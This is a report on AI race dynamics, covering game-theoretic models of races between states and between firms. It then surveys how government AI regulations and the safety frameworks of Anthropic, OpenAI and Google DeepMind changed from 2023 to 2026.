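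Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because a small sacrifice of safety then gives a much better chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer. States can relax if they discover a wide gap between them, but may cut safety drastically if they discover they are level. In an example with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. At lower values, luck matters more and even level rivals gain little by cutting safety, so the reassurance from discovering wide gaps outweighs the danger from discovering close races.

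Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both the winner and the loser carry out dangerous tests. Each state is then less careful, because its precautions slow only itself but benefit both states.

This is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states that expect rapid progress probably believe a race is decisive. If so, governments that expect AGI within a few years are the most likely to respond badly to news that a rival has caught up.

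Tan's *The Suicide Region* models why states might race towards a technology they think could destroy them. In the model, the United States and China each decide when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe would ruin both countries whichever of them caused it, so the risk of ruin doesn't affect a country's choice between deploying first and letting its rival do so. Both may therefore deploy early even if they expect to lose by it on average. The argument depends on the rival going ahead anyway with an equally dangerous system. If one side's restraint would make the other wait, or if the two could stop together, the risk would affect the choice.

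*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a bargain that could keep states from racing, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer because both states benefit from keeping it. But when the reward for being first is high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within certain limits.

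### Races between firms

A government can in principle bind all the firms under its control to one rule, and firms mostly compete for profits, which they can agree to share. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added profit-sharing to the model by Armstrong and colleagues by having every firm promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. This promise makes winning less valuable compared with losing, which has the same effect as reducing enmity.

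Suppose enmity is 1, the winner must donate half its profits, and firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents. The winner's benefits are then worth 0.8 instead of 1 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), which is 0.5 more than the loser's. This lowers effective enmity to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.32. Bova and colleagues found that firms often gain by joining such an agreement, especially when the race is dangerous. But in their model the agreement takes effect only after every competitor has signed, and they acknowledge that a firm with enough power might refuse to pay.

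#### More rivals and a critical market size

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good on average. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Tan makes a similar argument about states. This reasoning could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, although they might also expect the benefits to outweigh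 the danger.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. When there are few competitors, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms have enough for both speed and safety. A blanket limit on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in some markets. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments or a cautious public AI project could help in some circumstances. Their model covers the risk from racing, not whether the public should want a few companies to control such a powerful technology.

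#### When firms slow down by themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, at less than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once either firm's AI capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. Firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by keeping in step with safety research.

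Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The outcome then depends on the "effective hazard", roughly the rate at which racing leads to disaster:

- Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing. If both race, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 than if both pace, which more than makes up for the danger.
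- Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or pace.
- Above 1, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Slowing down against a rival that races anyway costs a firm 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the danger it avoids is now greater than that.

The middle range resembles a trust dilemma, because both firms would rather pace but neither can achieve it alone. Faster safety research and greater patience about profits both make pacing easier to sustain.

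Below the first threshold, both firms prefer to race, so for them it is not a race to the bottom. The public might see it differently, because Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. They note that firms would slow down more readily if they also cared about the harm to others.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Firms often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice for months that a firm has sped up. By then the firm has a lead it can keep. Whatever the delay, pacing fails if the danger is low and survives if it is high enough. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest stationing outside evaluators inside firms to report on unreleased models.

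This seems to conflict with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that knowledge of a rival can be dangerous. The results differ because the states in their model choose a safety level once, so information can only show them how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so they can also use information to reward restraint and respond to cheating. Openness is therefore more likely to help if rivals already have some agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government would probably find it harder to inspect a foreign laboratory than to place evaluators in one at home.

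#### A calibrated race between three laboratories

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a numerical model of a race between three AI companies in one country. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. Finishing the race early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would destroy all three companies.

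The inputs are illustrative, not estimates. Gan took four of them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario has three leading companies. Development at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which falls to about 40 percent if the government caps the risk each company may take. Gan then assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of competition to match. The 18 months is therefore an assumption, and the model adds a calculation of how that length would change under other conditions.

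| Conditions | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

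The common rule here is the shared research level that is best for the companies together. They would choose to go nearly four times more slowly than when racing, so the model meets the third test for a race to the bottom, which is that the competitors would have preferred joint restraint.

The three companies go faster than they would like because each hopes to win the prize and counts only a third of the danger it adds, since the other two bear the rest. If the prize did not depend on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If each company instead counted all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33 percent. These two causes strengthen each other, so there is no single correct figure for how much of the problem comes from the prize.

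In Gan's model, restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as that from a rule binding all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Rivals slow down somewhat in Gan's model too, but the other two companies still race each other.

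Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in the model they have as much reason to race as before. Audits might still lead them to do more safety research. If every company used 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The companies would also raise the share they use for capability research to 75 percent, which cancels part of the benefit. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent. The model does not measure how well the audits work, such as whether they would catch a dangerous AI system before release.

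An alternative to a speed limit is for every company to publish its discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would have to take into account all the danger its research creates, so in theory they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, they would publish late or withhold some results. Foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out, could also read whatever they published.

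That omission matters for the common rule too. A government might hesitate to let its companies spend almost six years on something that a rival country could do in 18 months. The calculation also ignores the income companies would lose by offering customers weaker models for longer. Gan's exact figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69. If development at full speed would take less than about 13 months, the assumed level of racing is no longer an equilibrium.

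### Evidence from history and experiments

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their model with past races. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the United States found itself close behind and hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret by 1990 and did not set off a race. The model predicts both results, because close rivals should compete harder when they know they are close. But the cases also have other explanations, since the United States already had a satellite programme before Sputnik, and most of South Africa's neighbours could not have built a bomb even if they had known about South Africa's.

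Experiments can hold such differences constant by giving all players the same rules. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind in a simplified AI race led players to make unsafe choices. This fits several of the models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower chooses less safety than the leader unless enmity is zero or the two are exactly level, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard may gamble. The experiment is weaker evidence about how large the effect would be in a real race, because its players do not risk their company, their country or their lives.

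## How governments' AI rules changed, 2023 to 2026

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted governments to write their first rules for powerful general-purpose AI systems. Most formal models of AI races predict that a country that fears losing will give up some safety. Laws can be used to partly test that prediction, because each has a date, a text and usually an official reason. But governments also loosen rules to save companies money, to satisfy lobbyists or because a new party has taken power, and often for several of these reasons at once.

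### The United States

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used a Cold War law on defence production to regulate AI. Developers had to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. No known model had reached that total at the time. The order did not give officials the power to stop a release.

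President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House called its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership (quoted in Abiri). In July the administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, which told agencies to look for other federal rules that held AI back. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a government body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation still runs voluntary tests of models before release for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, under a process that began under Biden.

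The administration and its allies also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. House Republicans revived the idea in November, and Trump promoted it online a day later (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). The Republicans hoped to attach the ban to the annual defence bill, but by early December their majority leader had conceded that this "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Axios had described a draft of that order as far weaker than legislation (*What Trump could do next on state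 AI laws*, 2025).

Meanwhile, states went ahead with their own AI rules. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and allowed the state to sue them over catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size, regardless of how people used them. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto to pressure from technology companies, which invoked the innovation race. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on the risks of each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

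New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. California and New York both raised their standards, though by less than their legislatures had voted for. New York's move toward California's law also resembles the California effect on a small scale, since companies could meet much of New York's law with work they already had to do for California.

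In 2026 the US federal government began to move back towards oversight. In April the AI company Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, an ability that alarmed Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May that would have let companies show new models to the government 14 to 90 days before release. TechYes' *Trump AI executive order* (2026) reports that he called off the signing at the last minute, worried that the order could "get in the way" of competing with China. The version he signed on 2 June asks for access at most 30 days before release, remains voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing.

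No other change in these years links a weaker safety measure so directly to a rival, but lobbying may have mattered just as much. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that the delay reportedly followed calls to the president from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The weakened order still added to federal oversight, so rivalry or lobbying limited an increase in safety rather than causing a decrease.

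Congress considered going further. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barring states from regulating model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger Senate draft, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. It would also let the government block an unsafe model, subject to appeal in court, and would override state laws.

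One of the Senate negotiators was Ted Cruz, a Republican who had warned in 2025 against burdening American developers with "European-style regulations". His change of position suggests that new evidence of danger can outweigh the fear of losing a race. But by late September the talks had stalled without producing a law, and Cruz said that his committee could not take up a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

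### The European Union

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The act bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It classes AI as high-risk in areas such as hiring, lending and policing, where providers must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must test for and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

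In November 2025 the Commission proposed a law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to delay and simplify parts of the act. Under this proposal, the high-risk duties would have begun only after the Commission had confirmed that technical standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates instead, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament passed the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start.

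| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images | None | December 2026 |
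| Safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Full powers for the Commission's AI Office to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus also loosened some duties permanently. An AI feature that only assists users no longer counts as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone, and machinery makers need to follow only the safety rules for their own sector. But the AI Office gained the power to inspect companies on site and became the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The EU's rules on the frontier-model dangers that worry people most were therefore stricter at the end of 2026 than a year earlier.

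The European Commission promised to cut costs without lowering protection. That is hard to believe during the delay, because a job applicant whom a biased system rejects in 2027 will have weaker rights than the original act would have given them. The expected savings are also small. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimates them at €297 million to €433 million, or less than one euro per EU inhabitant.

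Practical problems explain much of the delay. Standards bodies had not finished the high-risk standards, so companies would have had to prove that they met requirements nobody had yet spelled out. Some countries had not named enforcement authorities either. The Commission gave European competitiveness as one of its reasons but did not name a particular rival. A clearer link to a race appears in the 2024 competitiveness report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, which the Council of the EU cites as background in *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote. According to Lancieri and colleagues, Draghi's report criticised the AI Act as too complex and restrictive for a "global AI competition" in which the winner takes most of the gains. Abiri notes that the United States was also pressing its allies to deregulate. Competition probably made the EU readier to delay,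 but the missing standards might have forced some delay anyway.

### China

China softened its first generative AI rules before they took effect. A draft from April 2023 would have required a licence for every service and made providers responsible for the truth of their models' output. The final measures, in force since August 2023, omit both requirements and cover only services offered to the public. Companies must still register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and respect "core socialist values".

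Scholars disagree about how lenient China's rules are. Abiri cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China is deliberately lenient to give its firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, calls the measures "quite heavy-handed" and points out that the technology company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. Approval later became routine, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Chinese officials deliberate in private, so outsiders can only guess why they softened the draft. Companies still had more duties after August 2023 than before.

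Many of those duties protect the government's control over information more than they protect people from dangerous AI. Since September 2025, providers have also had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in its files, mainly to prevent deception. China's cabinet included a general AI law in its work plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. This suggests that stricter rules are coming, but developers do not yet have to do anything differently.

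### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires labels on AI-generated content, human oversight in areas such as health care and hiring, and safety measures for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year, and the maximum fine after that is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Japan's May 2025 AI law tells companies to cooperate with the government but has no penalties. Japan's leaders wanted it to be the easiest country in which to develop AI.

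Britain's government promised in July 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they had delayed it again, by at least a year, so that it could also cover copyright. Abiri adds that policymakers feared prescriptive rules would scare off investment. If these accounts are right, the loosening of rules in the United States helped delay regulation in Britain. Regulatory competition would spread this way even between allies.

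### Whether the EU's rules spread

Lancieri and colleagues predicted this kind of patchwork. They describe regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule, and companies comply, leave the country, or move the regulated activity abroad while still serving the country's customers. For instance, Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more permissive, and then let Europeans search them. A government can tolerate such evasion or extend its law beyond its borders. The AI Act is designed to prevent evasion by covering any company whose system affects the EU market, but a developer may still be able to avoid EU copyright law by training its models elsewhere.

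When many governments play this game, it can end in four ways:

- countries keep different rules, at a modest cost to companies;
- they agree on common rules;
- one country's strict rules spread through the Brussels effect;
- each country insists on its own rules whatever the cost, so companies must build separate products or leave.

Lancieri and colleagues expected AI rules to fragment, with occasional cooperation, because governments consider the technology too important to let foreigners write the rules. They thought the United States and Europe might align some of their rules, which would leave China worse off if it stayed isolated. In the magazine ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold described Trump's January 2025 order as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States, and warned that the worst outcome would be for countries to harmonise their rules on terms written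 by industry.

National rules did differ, as predicted, but by late 2026 the digital economy had not fully fragmented. Leading American developers still sold their models in Europe, and the United States and the EU had not formed a bloc on safety rules. Some of their rules became more alike without a treaty. California, New York and the EU all require the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Industry helped to weaken these requirements in both American states, but it did not write them alone.

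The EU's AI Act has spread abroad less than the GDPR did. South Korea and Vietnam passed laws that, like the EU's, impose more duties on riskier uses, and Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in December 2024. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI that year but postponed it before it took effect. Governments that borrow the EU's categories often leave out its heavy fines, as South Korea did.

Companies could also spread the EU's rules by following them everywhere, which is more likely for some duties than for others. Testing a model for its ability to help make weapons gives the same result wherever the model is sold, so a developer gains little by testing only for Europe. A label or a complaints procedure is easier to limit to one region. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, though Meta refused. Companies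 can also keep a product out of Europe, as Apple and Meta did with some of their AI models, citing unpredictable regulation. Lancieri and colleagues contrast this with Apple's worldwide adoption of the phone charging connector that the EU required.

### Whether giving up regulation helps to win a race

Abiri argues that dropping safety rules to compete with rival countries makes a country safer only if three assumptions are all true: the country gains a lasting lead, the rules would have slowed it down substantially, and being first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

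#### A lasting lead

The evidence against a lasting lead comes mainly from test scores. During 2024, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on difficult mathematics problems. Abiri explains that ideas spread as researchers change jobs and companies publish their models, while falling costs let latecomers catch up. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years.

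Test scores can exaggerate how close rivals are, because two models that answer almost every question correctly get similar scores even if one is much better at harder work. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, still trailed the leading American models by some months. This supports Abiri's view that leads are short, though even a few months might matter if a new ability has immediate military use.

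#### The cost of rules

Abiri's evidence that good rules need not slow companies down comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets new firms try out products under supervision, and those that took part raised about 15 percent more money. After Congress reformed the American drug regulator's review process, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of large investors named clear regulation as the main thing that would help the digital asset market, which includes cryptocurrencies, to grow, but this is weak evidence about AI.

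These examples show that regulators can speed up reviews, but companies that face no review still move faster. Abiri mentions Baidu's six-month wait to show that Chinese developers do face rules. The wait is evidence that rules can delay a company by about as long as the gap between the leading countries in AI. Abiri also concedes that bad rules are expensive, citing a 2010 American banking law that raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

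Economists have found similar harms in digital markets. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave, while the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but some that were never released might have become popular. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels effect, blames Europe's technological lag more on divided capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration rules than on digital regulation. Both can be right, since regulation may harm small companies without being the main reason Europe lags.

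American officials argue for deregulation by saying that rules are costly. Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". S&P Global (2025) reports a claim by Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion through cheaper purchases and higher tax revenue. Wagener's employer represents technology companies, and most of that figure depends on the size of the expected productivity boom and how much of it state laws would prevent. The cost argument is more convincing for a small company facing fifty different state laws than for the few developers that SB 53 covers, which can easily afford to write a safety report.

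#### A net gain in security

Abiri argues that an AI race without rules makes every country less safe. In the near term it makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then it helps more people make biological weapons, and eventually it could produce AI that nobody controls. Rivals would soon match the leader's abilities, but the risks the leader took to get ahead would be permanent.

The opposing view is that a country with the best technology can deter attacks and protect itself before others catch up. Mythos Preview gives this view some support, because an American company had the model first and could restrict access while organisations repaired their software. A Chinese or criminal group with the same lead could have used the model to break into their systems. But the lead was valuable because the company held the model back, which took testing and a willingness to delay sales. A government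 that wants this benefit therefore has reason to keep some safety rules, at least for testing models and protecting them from theft.

### Testing for a race to the bottom

For each of the main changes, the table shows whether standards fell and whether rivals were the reason, which are the first two tests for a race to the bottom.

| Change | Effect on safety duties | Main reason given | Part played by a rival country |
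|---|---|---|---|
| United States revokes the 2023 order (2025) | Loosened | Burden on innovation | The White House wanted to stay ahead, mainly of China |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Tightened | Catastrophic risk | None |
| American order on early access (2026) | Tightened, by less than planned | Cyberattacks | Trump cited China when he delayed it |
| EU's Digital Omnibus (2026) | Mostly delayed, partly loosened and partly tightened | Missing standards and cost | Indirect, through fear of falling behind |
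| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Tightened, by less than planned | Development and security | Scholars suspect it |
| China's labelling rules (2025) | Tightened | Deceptive content | None stated |
| South Korea's Basic Act (2026) | Tightened, with fines delayed | Trust and competitiveness | None named |
| Britain's promised AI bill | Delayed | Need for a broader bill | Reported wish to stay in line with the United States |

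Only the US federal government clearly removed a safety duty that already applied to frontier developers. The EU postponed duties that had not yet taken effect, and China and South Korea added new ones. Governments often adopted weaker rules than they had first proposed, which a count of new laws would not show. Rivalry between nations could still be keeping standards from rising as fast as the dangers, which would be a kind of race to the bottom.

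Rivalry with China was the American government's main public argument, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause. A Republican president would probably have revoked Biden's order even without a Chinese competitor. The Republican Party had promised to repeal it in its 2024 election platform, which said the order imposed left-wing ideas. A week after Trump revoked it, Sacks said the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that Trump was right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But DeepSeek released its model on the day of the revocation, so the model's success cannot have been the reason for it.

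In 2025 Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that state rules could weaken national security. A political group funded by the industry said that a patchwork of state rules would "slow us in the race against China", according to TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. These companies would save money under weaker rules whether or not China was catching up. Talk of a race may have made their requests more persuasive, but the Senate still rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws almost unanimously.

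The third condition, a shared preference for strict rules, fits the EU better than the United States. The EU hoped other countries would adopt its standards, then delayed some of them partly because competitors had not done so. American statements are harder to interpret. Sacks's complaint implies that rules might be acceptable if China had them too, and Abiri reports that the US government rejected global limits, arguing that authoritarian rivals would ignore them. Both objections are about trust, which inspections or an enforceable agreement could improve. Vance, however, objected to heavy regulation itself. A government that shares his view would keep its rules light even if China's were strict, and the outcome would then reflect disagreement about the danger of AI more than a race that nobody wanted.

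## How AI companies' safety practices changed, 2023 to 2026

Laws still leave many safety decisions to AI developers. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but they can rewrite a framework as long as they publish the new version and explain the change. Competition could therefore lead developers to weaken their safety practices even if no government changes its laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each revised their frameworks since 2023, and all three frameworks now take into account what other companies do. There is less evidence about how the companies behave in practice, and it is more mixed.

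### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, before the other two companies. It sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 3, for example, applied to models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. It required security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to get past, and tests in which experts tried to extract dangerous information. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its precautions, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

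Anthropic also wrote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not treat dangerous models at other companies as a justification for its own. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency in which someone such as "a rogue state" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only after consulting governments.

In a footnote to the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection and put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, an argument it had rejected in 2023. It promised that if it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The main text still committed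 the company to pause training if a new model became too capable for its security measures.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the promise to pause. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. For models that can automate AI research, those recommendations include security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic promises ambitious security research for the same models, but no fixed level of protection.

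Some commitments now depend on what competitors do. Two of these commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
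| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in that case but does not promise to. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, close races are the most dangerous.

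Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

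In a post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous tests and a political climate hostile to regulation, as well as competition. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Some of the old policy's higher requirements might have been impossible for one company to meet. The think tank RAND describes security that would stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

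*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, though the research centre's first reaction was also rather negative. Both points are fair. Anthropic withdrew a promise about future models, but that promise was most valuable in the situation it no longer covers, when stopping would be expensive and competitors would not stop too. Anthropic also judges for itself whether competitors are careful enough, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that they are not.

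### OpenAI's exception for careless competitors

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised not to release any model that it still rated as high-risk after adding safeguards. It made no exception for what competitors did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, added one. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger, provided that it:

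- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI's reason for the exception is that another company's careless release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the exception as a response to changes among leading developers. The argument works best in the narrow case where anyone can download a model that explains how to make a particular weapon, because another model's refusal then achieves little. The argument works less well if many companies rely on it. Each might add only a little danger, but an attacker would have several poorly protected models to try, and a government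 that wanted to restore the safeguards would have to persuade several companies.

The last condition limits how far standards could fall. Two companies with this condition could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But both could still lower their standards almost to the level of a third company without it.

OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary decisions. When its internal safety group judges whether a model has enough safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning similar models released by other companies and how well those companies safeguard them. The four conditions do not apply to this step, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

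Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception and of OpenAI's decision to stop treating persuasion as one of the main dangers it must test for. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle the problem through other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. It did not cite competitors as a reason for changing how it treats persuasion.

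### Google DeepMind's comparison with other models

In February 2025, the *Frontier Safety Framework* of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, warned that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Its reason was that some precautions do society little good unless every leading developer takes them. For instance, protecting one model from thieves is less useful if they can steal an equally powerful one elsewhere. The September 2025 version kept this reasoning but dropped the warning from that passage.

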